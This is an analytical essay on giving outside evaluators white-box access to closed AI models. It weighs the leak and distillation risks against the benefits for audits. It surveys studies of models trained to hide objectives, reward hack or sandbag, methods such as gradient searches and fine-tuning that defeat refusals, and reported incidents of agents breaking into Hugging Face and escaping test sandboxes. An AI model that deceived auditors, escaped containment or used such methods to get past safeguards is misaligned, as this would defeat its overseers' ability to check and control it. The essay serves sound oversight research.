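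The answer also depends on how well the developer protects its public product. When anyone with enough fake accounts could collect Claude's reasoning, leaked evaluation transcripts would have been of little use to a rival. If Anthropic's new defences really have cut that collection by 90–99%, the same transcripts are now more useful to a rival, and giving them to evaluators adds more risk than before.

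Developers have stronger legal recourse against evaluators than against distillers. Sokhansanj argues that a model's ordinary answers are unlikely to count as trade secrets, because anyone with an account can get them, but that hidden reasoning or token probabilities would be more likely to qualify. An evaluator who signed a confidentiality agreement and then passed those on would be much easier to sue than a foreign company behind thousands of fake accounts.

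### Is a copied model a danger to the public?

Much of this looks like a commercial dispute. If a rival learns the width of GPT-3.5, or trains a cheaper model on Claude's answers, the developer loses money and its customers may gain an alternative. Sokhansanj argues that lawful distillation can help prevent a few companies from dominating AI. Developers also have an interest in presenting competition as a threat to national security.

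They reply that a copy lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic argued in February that distilled models are unlikely to keep those protections, and that the risk multiplies if the copier publishes the weights. It now points to GLM-5.3 and accuses the model's developer, Z.ai, of extracting cyber capabilities from American models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards in 64–100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

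The part of this reply about safeguards is weaker than it sounds, because users could have trained out GLM-5.3's refusals even if Z.ai had built the model entirely from its own data. It is also unclear whether distillation removes safeguards or passes them on, and Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI study this.

The stronger part of the argument is that if copying lets an open developer match a closed model sooner, everyone gets those abilities sooner, including criminals. Defenders get them sooner too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, but organisations that are slow to install fixes have less time to prepare.

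Suppose there is a 1% chance that an evaluator's material reaches an open developer, and that it would bring the next open model forward by a month. The expected acceleration is about seven hours. That is tiny compared with a lag of four to seven months, though slow organisations would lose the whole month if a leak did happen. Material that revealed only the model's width would probably not bring the next open model forward. But if someone posted the full weights online, as happened with LLaMA in 2023, the lag for that model would disappear immediately.

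Commercial losses can also affect safety indirectly. Anthropic would no longer pause development without a significant lead over a competitor, so a leak that wiped out its lead could make it unwilling to pause, even if the leaked material was useless to criminals.

If the American accusations are true, closed models' answers have helped make open models as good as they are, and refusing access to evaluators can't reverse that. A developer can still prevent a leak that speeds up the next open model. The secrets most likely to speed it up are the weights, detailed training methods and large volumes of raw reasoning. An evaluator can study activations and gradients on the developer's servers without taking away any of these.

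## Does it matter who gets the access, and in what form?

An evaluator who takes away a copy of the weights could publish the model, while one who trains a probe on the developer's servers could not, though people often describe both as having white-box access.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson's *Position Paper* (2024) points out that a developer can give different access to its own staff, regulators, safety organisations, outside researchers and the public. An estimate of the risk of "white-box access" is therefore of little use unless it specifies who gets the access and what they may do with it.

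### Five uses of a model's internals

In the table below, a dagger (†) marks help that a misuser could already get from an open model, if that model is good enough for the job.

| What the outsider does | Misuse against third parties | Attacks on the live product | Loss of the developer's secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads activations | Almost no direct help † | Can imitate a filter that reads activations, and practise on the imitation | Reveals the model's width and, with enough raw data, perhaps weights |
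| Changes activations | May suppress refusals while the model runs † | Shows where safety training is weak, but customers can't change activations | Little, if the interface returns only text |
| Computes gradients | Finds prompts that defeat refusals † | Finds prompts that anyone could type into the product | Raw gradients reveal activations, and perhaps weights |
| Fine-tunes the model | Removes refusals and may teach new skills † | Shows which refusals are easy to undo | Little, if the altered copy stays on the developer's servers |
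| Copies the weights | All of the above, with no monitoring or time limit † | Attackers can practise at leisure | The whole model |

All the daggers are in the misuse column because an open model helps people attack the live product only if prompts developed on it also work on that product, and it contains none of the developer's secrets.

An evaluator who already has a helpful-only version has no refusals left to remove, so much of the misuse column would matter little even if open models didn't exist. Fine-tuning could still teach the model something new, although when OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss, the model barely got better at hacking.

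Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, argued in a GPT-3.5-era policy brief that commercial fine-tuning services can bridge the gap in risk between closed and open models. If a developer sells such a service, letting an evaluator fine-tune the model adds only the ability to do fine-tuning that the service would have blocked.

Among the uses that don't release the weights, computing gradients needs the most caution because it can produce prompts that work for people who never had access. Reading activations is safer, as long as the raw numbers stay on the server.

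A developer can grant these permissions separately. It could let evaluators train probes and fine-tune a private copy from their own offices, allow gradient searches only on its premises, and never release the weights.

### The RUSI taskforce's ratings

The most systematic attempt to rate these hazards is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. It draws on three online workshops, held between October and December 2025, and on consultations with individual experts. In all, 39 people took part, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of AI companies.

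The paper sets out seven categories of security risk and adds "weaponisation" as a possible outcome. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each of them. These are the ratings for typing prompts, for reading a model's internals and for changing them:

| Risk | Prompts and outputs | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft: someone gets a working copy, through the weights or distillation | Medium | High | Medium |
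| Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by planting a backdoor | Not applicable | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak or other safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure of sensitive information | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise: someone steals an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
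| Access persistence: access outlasts the agreement | Medium | Not applicable | High |
| Weaponisation: someone uses the model to do real-world harm | Medium | Medium | High |

"High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it contributes indirectly.

The taskforce left open models out of its scope, so its ratings don't measure how much risk access adds beyond what open models already allow. Changing a closed model's internals would get a "high" for weaponisation whether or not criminals could do the same to a model they had downloaded. The paper's example of model manipulation is WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, whose creator claimed to have built it by fine-tuning an open model, GPT-J 6B, on data about malware.

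The ratings also don't subtract what the public can already do with the closed product. Typing prompts is rated "high" for jailbreaks, while reading the internals is rated "medium". That makes sense under the taskforce's definition, since people carry out jailbreaks by typing prompts. But every customer can already do that, so the "high" rating is no reason to refuse an evaluator the same access.

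The categories are also too broad to determine what access a particular evaluator should get. "Reading internals" covers both activations and weights, and it is rated "high" for theft because someone could take the weights directly. An interface that never releases the weights removes most of that danger. "Changing internals" covers both fine-tuning and temporary changes to activations. Gradients have no separate rating, although they may be the most useful kind of access for attacking a live product.

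The "high" rating for model manipulation applies only if the altered model reaches other people. If an evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy and the developer then deletes it, the evaluator can't plant a backdoor in the version that customers use.

Once open models, the public product and separate copies are taken into account, the remaining "high" ratings concern theft, accidental exposure and access that continues after the agreement ends. A developer can reduce all three risks by keeping the weights on its own servers, limiting what leaves those servers and closing accounts on time.

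Google supported the project and, as a developer of closed models, has an interest in how serious these risks appear. But Hurel and colleagues oppose blanket restrictions and want shared standards that would make access easier to grant. They describe the ratings as indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical, so the matrix is more useful as a checklist of what could go wrong than as a measure of how likely it is.

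### The developer's own staff

Some of the developer's employees already have access to the weights and training methods that no open model contains. Their access provides another baseline.

Supporters of outside access used this baseline in a July 2026 LessWrong discussion of Cleo Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026), which argues that safety researchers and auditors should get roughly the same access to models as a developer's employees. Nardo was mainly concerned with using the models to speed up research. A commenter argued that access for studying the models, such as through fine-tuning and internals, was comparably important. The commenter conceded that fine-tuning interfaces might leak intellectual property and make misuse easier, but thought a developer could probably admit outsiders without increasing the risk much if they were, say, a fifth as numerous as the employees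 with access.

Suppose 500 employees have access to a model's internals, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 4.9%. These are invented figures, but they show what the argument depends on:

| Outsiders added | Each outsider's risk of leaking | Total chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.9% |
| 10 | Same as an employee's | 5.0% |
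| 100 | Same as an employee's | 5.8% |
| 100 | Five times an employee's | 9.5% |

Ten evaluators hardly change the total risk of a leak. A hundred raise it by about a fifth if they are as careful as the staff, and nearly double it if each is five times as likely to leak as a staff member. The argument that outside access adds little risk is therefore strong for a handful of evaluators and much weaker for an open programme with hundreds of researchers.

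It also differs from the argument about open models, because the employees' access doesn't give a criminal a substitute for what an evaluator might leak. In the example, there is about a 95% chance that no employee leaks the secret that year, in which case a leak by an evaluator does its full damage.

The comparison with employees does show how much risk the developer already accepts in return for useful work. A company that accepts a 4.9% chance of a leak so that its staff can build a model needs a good reason to refuse the extra 0.1 percentage points that would come from letting outsiders check it. It could say that the existing risk is too high, but then it should also be restricting its own staff.

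The staff risk may be substantial. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* claimed that most researchers at AI companies could trivially learn the architecture, easily misuse the weights, and plausibly steal them with enough effort and creativity. This was the judgment of a safety research organisation, not a measurement. But Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software that Google uses to train AI.

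If Redwood was right, an evaluator who uses an interface that hides the weights would be less dangerous than a typical researcher employed by the AI company.

However, the baseline risk from employees' access may fall. Tinker lets its users train a model without handling the weights directly, and Redwood Research hoped that developers would adopt something similar for their own researchers. The LessWrong commenter expected them to, because companies will want to rely less on trusting every employee. Outsiders would then look riskier by comparison, but the developer could give them the same secure interface at little extra cost.

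### Are outsiders as safe as employees?

Developers choose their employees and can dismiss them. They can also choose their evaluators, and Hurel and colleagues recommend screening the individuals and assessing their organisation's security before granting access. But a developer has less control over who else works at an evaluator's office or how quickly that office installs security updates.

Staff have stronger legal and financial ties to a developer than outside evaluators do. *Let's have more partial insiders*, another LessWrong post, lists ties that can bind a person to an AI company, including confidentiality agreements, limits on talking to rival companies' researchers, and shares in the company. An evaluator can sign a confidentiality agreement but usually won't lose valuable shares if a secret gets out. Casper and colleagues doubt that, without legal backing, developers could get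 auditors to follow protective measures as reliably as employees do. An evaluator whose business depends on developers' trust still has a strong reason to be careful, though an academic doing a one-off project has less to lose.

Evaluators may also work for several developers at once, so one evaluator might hold confidential material from competing companies. Charnock and colleagues suggest separating duties, as other industries do, so an evaluation firm could assign different people to each developer. This arrangement is harder for an organisation with only a few specialists.

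Evaluators usually have access for much less time than staff. Ten evaluators with 20 working days each have 200 person-days of access, while 500 employees working 220 days a year have 110,000. If the chance of a leak grew in proportion to time, the evaluators would add only about 0.2% to the risk from staff. But this assumes that the developer closes the evaluators' accounts when the work ends. It also doesn't apply to copied weights, which an evaluator could keep indefinitely.

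The risk of stolen logins is the most serious weakness in the comparison between outside evaluators and new employees, because it depends on the number of organisations with access as well as the number of people. Ten new employees join a network that the developer already defends, whereas ten evaluators from ten organisations give attackers ten more networks to try, some of them probably much less secure.

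Attackers have exploited this kind of connection elsewhere. According to Hurel and colleagues, Google reported in August 2025 that hackers had stolen access tokens used by Drift, a chatbot made by the software company Salesloft. Businesses that trusted Salesloft as a supplier had connected Drift to their customer records in Salesforce, and the hackers used the tokens to extract large amounts of data.

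A participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that evaluators might want to keep their special access secret, since publicity could attract hackers and spies looking for their keys. Another thought this was a poor reason not to say whether they had tested a model without its restrictions, since they could do so without revealing which employees hold logins.

### How LLaMA's weights became public

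In one well-known case, weights given to outside researchers became public. Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone then posted the full model, including the weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

Hurel and colleagues class the leak of Meta's model as accidental exposure and blame human error, technical error and inadequate protection. Meta didn't intend to publish the model, but posting it on BitTorrent takes deliberate effort, so "accidental" describes Meta's part in the leak better than the uploader's.

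Meta vetted applicants but gave those it approved weights they could copy. One untrustworthy recipient is then enough to cause a leak. If each recipient has a 1 in 1,000 chance of posting the weights, the chance of a leak is about 1% with ten recipients and 63% with a thousand. Vetting would have to become far stricter as the programme grew to keep the total risk constant.

If Meta had kept LLaMA's weights on its own servers and given the researchers logins, a dishonest researcher could have shared a password or some results, but Meta could have cancelled the password. The LLaMA leak is therefore strong evidence against sending weights to large numbers of people, but much weaker evidence against letting a few evaluators compute gradients through an interface.

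After the leak, anyone considering sharing a model of similar ability had to count LLaMA among the models that misusers could already download. Meta later published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2.

### Interfaces, on-site rooms and contracts

Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal ways to reduce the chance ($q$ in the added-risk formula) that access reaches someone who would misuse it. They think these measures could reduce the risk of leaks to a level comparable to that of common existing practices. This is still a prediction, because their evidence comes mainly from other industries.

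The main technical measure is an interface that runs the evaluator's analysis on the developer's servers. In one version, evaluators get full access to a mock model and mock data, use them to write and debug their tests, and then submit the tests to run on the real model. A thief who steals an evaluator's login gets only what the interface allows, and only until the developer notices and closes the account. Hurel and colleagues recommend two-step logins, hardware security keys and automatic expiry dates, which make such a theft harder and less useful.

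The interface does little to stop a dishonest authorised evaluator, who can still ask a helpful-only model for help with an attack or write down a prompt that gets round the safeguards. Logs would help the developer catch them, but perhaps too late to prevent harm.

On-site work gives evaluators more freedom with less risk of theft. They could have unrestricted white-box access in a secure room at the developer's offices but take nothing away. An attacker who broke into the evaluator's network would find no login that works from outside. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. However, evaluators have to travel, and they can still remember what they learned.

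Contracts set out what evaluators may keep, publish or discuss, and what happens if they break the rules. They can deter someone who has a reputation or assets to lose, but not a foreign intelligence agency or a thief. Casper and colleagues draw on the example of financial auditing. American auditors must meet common professional standards and follow conflict-of-interest laws, and public agencies enforce these requirements. AI evaluators have no equivalent regulator, so a developer would mostly have to enforce its own contracts.

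Disclosure agreements may matter more than penalties for weak points in a live product. If evaluators report a dangerous prompt promptly and keep it confidential until the developer has updated its filters, a later leak of their notes does less damage.

These measures protect the weights much better than they prevent misuse by an authorised person. A developer could avoid much of that remaining risk by sharing only models that open ones have already matched. Prompts that work against the live product would still be a danger, because an evaluator can write them in a notebook and take them away.

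Charnock and colleagues warn that setting up security safeguards takes staff time and experience that developers may lack. Some of the more advanced tools aren't ready for routine use on large models. Secure enclaves are protected areas of hardware where an evaluator's test can run on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's material, but they still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. For a small number of evaluators, a locked room and a supervised computer may be quicker.

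## If open models are good enough for attackers, are they good enough for researchers?

A developer can also use the existence of open models to argue against giving researchers access to a closed one. If a criminal gains little from a closed model's internals because a downloadable model is nearly as good, a researcher should gain little from them for the same reason. The researcher can download the open model, train probes on it, compute its gradients and publish the results without signing anything. Access to the closed model would then add little risk but also little knowledge, so even a small risk would be hard to justify.

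This symmetry objection is right that the benefit of access, like the risk, must be measured against a baseline. The benefit is what researchers learn with the internals minus what they could learn without them. Without them, researchers can study an open model or test the closed model by sending it prompts (black-box testing). The objection uses the open model as the baseline, but black-box testing of the closed one is often the better substitute.

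### Abilities and facts

A comparable open-weight model can replace a closed one for an attacker who just needs a capable model, but not for a researcher who needs to check the closed model itself.

Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can use any sufficiently capable model, but an auditor wants facts about a particular one, such as whether a flaw in its training gave it a hidden objective. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved. An equally capable open model would not have helped them, because it had not taken part in the attack.

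This reply also applies to an attacker who wants to hijack a particular product. Like the auditor, the attacker needs to know where that model breaks, and attacks developed on open models often fail against the best-defended closed ones. A list of the model's weak points is valuable to both, so some of the access that an auditor can't get from an open model would also help an attacker in ways an open model can't.

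### General questions about language models

The reply is weakest when researchers aren't asking about a particular model. A researcher studying how language models store facts, or testing whether a new kind of lie detector works at all, can start with any reasonably capable model.

Many researchers who study the inner workings of language models don't yet use the best open ones. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 papers in this field and noted the largest open model in each. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%, even though much better open models were already available. The survey covers papers only up to 2024, so the figure may have changed.

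Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that cost and engineering are part of the reason. Running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips, so it has to be spread over several machines. Their service, NDIF, keeps large open models loaded on shared servers, where researchers can run experiments that read or change the models' activations. For general questions, a service like this may help more researchers than access to closed models would.

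NDIF also suggests that de facto white-box access can work, although a developer running such a service for a closed model would have to limit what users could save.

Some behaviours appear only in the most capable models, so an open model may not have them yet. A scientist can often wait the four to seven months it takes open models to catch up, but an auditor who has to decide whether a model is safe to release next month can't.

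### Can an open model explain a closed one?

Researchers may also study why an open model gave an answer and assume that a closed model gave the same answer for the same reason. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

Their main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question they measured how strongly a model leaned towards "yes":

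$$\ell = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}).$$

Then they deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much $\ell$ changed. Suppose two models each give "yes" a probability of 80%, so $\ell$ is about 1.39 for both. Deleting the first sentence lowers the probability to 50% in one model and to 75% in the other, so $\ell$ changes by 1.39 in the first model and 0.29 in the second. The first model therefore relied on that sentence much more, even though both models gave the same answer to the full text.

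"Prediction fidelity" is the squared correlation between two models' values of $\ell$, and "attribution fidelity" is the squared correlation between the changes in $\ell$. A score of 1 means one model's numbers predict the other's perfectly, and 0 means they don't help predict them. Across all pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. Random noise can't account for these low scores, because repeated measurements put the highest score that noise would allow at 0.913 or more.

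Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models that give the same answer often do so for different reasons. The contrast is weaker than the two medians suggest, because much of the agreement on predictions comes from both models getting the answer right. Among questions whose correct answer was "no", prediction fidelity was 0.407 and attribution fidelity was 0.429. But prediction fidelity is lower on these questions while attribution fidelity is no higher, so an open model is still an unreliable guide to what a closed one relies on.

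In easy cases, where one sentence strongly supported the answer, the open model Qwen 2.5-14B picked out the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time. A simple method that counted overlapping words was right 63% of the time, and chance would give 29%. On the other two-thirds of the questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time.

Similar internals can also mislead researchers. The open models' attention patterns, which show how much a model draws on each part of the text, were very similar (median agreement 0.904). But the researchers could learn almost nothing from one model's attention pattern about which sentences influenced another model's answer (0.002).

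These tests covered only questions with a fixed set of answers, and they compared how models respond to edits rather than the mechanisms behind the responses. Chlenski and colleagues also had to leave out Claude and GPT-5, whose interfaces don't return log probabilities. A developer that tells researchers to study an open model instead could at least give them enough log probabilities to check how well the substitute works.

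### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers can't find an objective that only a closed model has by studying an open one. The best-known experiment on finding hidden objectives is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic researchers and others published in 2025. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then challenged four teams to identify the objective. It was a form of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted.

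*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send prompts failed. Supporters of white-box access can cite this result, but it doesn't show how much the internals helped. The training data may have revealed the objective, and a developer can share data without sharing internals. One team's failure is also weak evidence about what prompting can achieve.

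*AuditBench*, a larger successor, used different training methods to produce 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and was trained not to confess it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per run at the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

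| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the model has to continue a reply that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering: changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

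The three most successful tools were all black-box. Each used a second AI model to write a wide range of prompts, and without it did no better than ordinary chat. Honesty steering, a white-box tool, did harm because it made models confess to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

White-box tools helped on some models. Five of these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where the researchers had instilled the behaviour through documents describing it and used the weaker training against confession. When the training against confession was stronger, the agent did slightly worse with the same tools than with chat alone.

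One model had a bias against AI regulation. In one version of that model, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs using chat. It found the bias in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, and in 14 with another white-box tool. But with each of two black-box tools, it found the bias in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour, but user sampling did, because the model kept inventing users who claimed to work there.

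Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, often misread good evidence, so a skilled person might get more out of the same white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours added by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training.

Prefilling also worked better in another study. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model, for instance, tailored its advice to the user's gender but denied knowing it. White-box tools helped an AI auditor guess the secrets, but starting the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" helped more.

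Prefilling and user sampling require no access to a model's internals, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them. A developer could therefore help auditors a lot by providing these tools, without sharing any internals.

### What black-box tests can't establish

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued for white-box testing partly because it can find more faults. They also argued that prompts can reveal faults but can't rule them out. A model that answered a thousand prompts honestly might still answer another dishonestly. If researchers understood the computation behind the answers, they could predict how the model would behave on prompts that nobody has tried.

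Results since then suggest that this is still a long way off. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to distinguish lies from honest replies in four open models. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 conversations but no internal activations, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With one layer of activations, they scored 0.92 after 100 conversations and 0.98 after 3,000. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, so an auditor might not need the other layers.

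But the probes had learned to recognise one kind of lie, told by models that were instructed to deceive. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds, even with full access and all the data. If such a probe detects no lie, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model isn't lying in some new way.

Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who cheats more crudely, by reporting the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's final decisions couldn't detect this, however many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw score and all its hidden layers raised the auditor's average score from 0.50 to about 0.7. The experiment used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so it shows that internals can expose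 this kind of cheating, but not how well they would do so in a language model.

For other audits, internals hardly matter. When Goyal and colleagues measured how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, more queries reduced the error by up to 0.10, while more access reduced it by at most 0.03. This difference is in the classifier's outputs, so an auditor can measure it without seeing the internals.

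A third argument is that a model's account of its own reasoning may be false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some explained the rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some described a false rule. An AI auditor saw ten decisions and tried to predict the rest.

| The model's explanations | Ten decisions only | With the model's explanation | With the best gradient-based tool |
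|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| None | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Gradients were most useful when the auditor couldn't trust the model, which is when an audit matters most. The gain was under five percentage points, but it grew to about ten when the auditor saw only three decisions. The other white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders, added almost nothing. Gradients are also among the riskiest internals to share, which makes access agreements harder to design.

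How much a white-box tool helps can also depend on the type of fault. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases that researchers had planted in models' medical reasoning. All three white-box tools helped it find racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding age bias.

UK AISI's experience partly supports Casper and colleagues' case for using fine-tuning to audit models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report that testers looking for models that hid their abilities learned more from the models' internals than from prompting, and most from training the models further. The testers still classified only two of five models correctly.

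Most of this evidence comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters. Using it to estimate what auditors would gain from a frontier model's internals assumes that open models are good substitutes for closed ones, and *Surrogate Fidelity* questions that assumption. A developer could test the benefit directly by hiding behaviours in copies of its own model and inviting several outside teams to find them. Some teams would get only chat access, some would also get prefilling, and some would get both, plus activations or gradients on the developer's servers.

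## Do developers overstate the security risk to limit scrutiny?

Developers decide who may study their models' internals, and critics suspect that some of them cite security to avoid embarrassing findings. That suspicion contains three separate accusations. The first is that a developer has a motive to exaggerate the risk, because damaging findings could lose it customers. The second is that the developer's conduct doesn't fit its stated reason, because it gives other outsiders access to the same internals. The third is that the developer is lying about the risk.

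Each accusation needs different evidence. A critic can establish a motive just by knowing how a bad finding would hurt the developer. Establishing a mismatch requires two cases with about the same security risk that the developer treated differently. Establishing insincerity requires evidence of what the decision-makers believed, such as internal messages or testimony. There is strong evidence of a motive and some evidence of a mismatch, but hardly any public evidence of insincerity.

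A developer can also overstate the risk without lying. Executives who benefit from secrecy may come to believe that openness is dangerous. Security staff may overestimate the risk because they take the blame for leaks but not for flaws that outsiders never got the chance to find.

### The motive

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers have an incentive to keep audits shallow. They pointed to Google's lobbying in 2021 to narrow the access that regulators would get under the EU's draft AI Act.

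Developers' financial and legal stakes have risen since then. Reuters reported in October 2026 that the leading companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock-market listings. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anything an outside evaluator writes could become evidence in such a lawsuit.

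Developers also have reasons to give outsiders access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to guard against blind spots and earn trust.

A motive to exaggerate tells us little about any particular refusal, because a developer with a real secret would refuse as well. Suppose honestly worried developers refuse white-box access 80% of the time, and developers using security as an excuse refuse it 90% of the time. If both kinds are equally common, the chance that a developer who refuses is making an excuse is

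$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8} \approx 53\%,$$

barely more than the 50% we started with. Now suppose a developer refuses even a supervised session with a retired model. If 10% of the honest developers and 50% of the others would do that, the chance rises to 83%. These percentages are invented, but they show which refusals are worth a critic's attention: the ones that a real security worry would rarely produce.

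### The developers' reasons

OpenAI (2025) described strict access controls to protect its training environments and "high value algorithmic secrets". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Because Anthropic states its commercial reason openly, it is harder to accuse the company of presenting that reason as a security concern.

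According to Reuters, both companies also feared that evaluators working on their premises could carry proprietary information to a competitor. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The bar on simultaneous work closely fits the stated fear, while having staff watch could also make it harder for employees to speak frankly to evaluators.

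Nor is the fear of copying far-fetched, since developers have reported rivals using thousands of fake accounts to harvest their models' answers.

OpenAI has described incidents in which a misconfigured test environment let its models reach the public internet during third-party evaluations. These are good evidence that an evaluator's own security matters, but developers have made similar mistakes. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts how Claude models got out of test environments that were supposed to be sealed and into other organisations' systems. A model that can use tools may escape from a badly configured test whether or not the tester can see its activations, so these incidents are a reason for better containment but little evidence about whether sharing internals adds risk.

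Evaluators accept much of the developers' case. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, argues that white-box access is compatible with protecting security and intellectual property, but only if someone builds the infrastructure for it. Apollo Research also wants to assess whole training runs, which it concedes would involve extremely sensitive intellectual property.

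Evaluators also have information to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) therefore treats confidentiality as a problem for both developers and evaluators. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) likewise discusses safeguards for evaluators as well as for the developer's data. Most of the specialists on both sides of the debate agree that the security risk is real, but they disagree about how much it should limit evaluators' access.

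### What the 2026 agreements include

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced its first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later.

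| Evaluator | Developer | Access described | Are internals mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly like Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | No |
| METR | OpenAI | Sampling from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, plus transcripts and monitoring records | No |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, flagged behaviour; six people for four months | No |
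| Transluce | OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results; six weeks | No |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Use of Goodfire's own platform to analyse models, including during training | Yes, as "model internals" |

Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the details of METR's arrangement at Anthropic, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's terms at length. In these descriptions, neither company promises anyone gradients or a copy of the weights.

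Access to checkpoints doesn't necessarily mean access to weights, even though a checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training. OpenAI described METR's access as "sampling" from checkpoints, which means sending prompts and collecting replies. That is black-box access, though to an unusually interesting set of models. The terms for Apollo Research are vaguer, offering checkpoints along with tools and computing power for independent tests.

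METR may be able to do more at Anthropic. Apollo Research notes that Anthropic's staff have suppressed the internal signals by which Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview recognise that they are being tested. If Anthropic's risk-assessment teams can run such experiments, evaluators with roughly equivalent access might be able to as well. However, Reuters reported that model architecture would remain off limits. Raw activations would reveal the model's width, so METR would probably have to use an interface that returned only results. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead listed "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic could redact from METR's reports, which would mean METR could see them but not publish them.

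Goodfire comes closest to white-box access. OpenAI announced its arrangement with Goodfire after Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that no external evaluator had piloted such access to a closed model. But Goodfire is an unusual auditor because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi remarks that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

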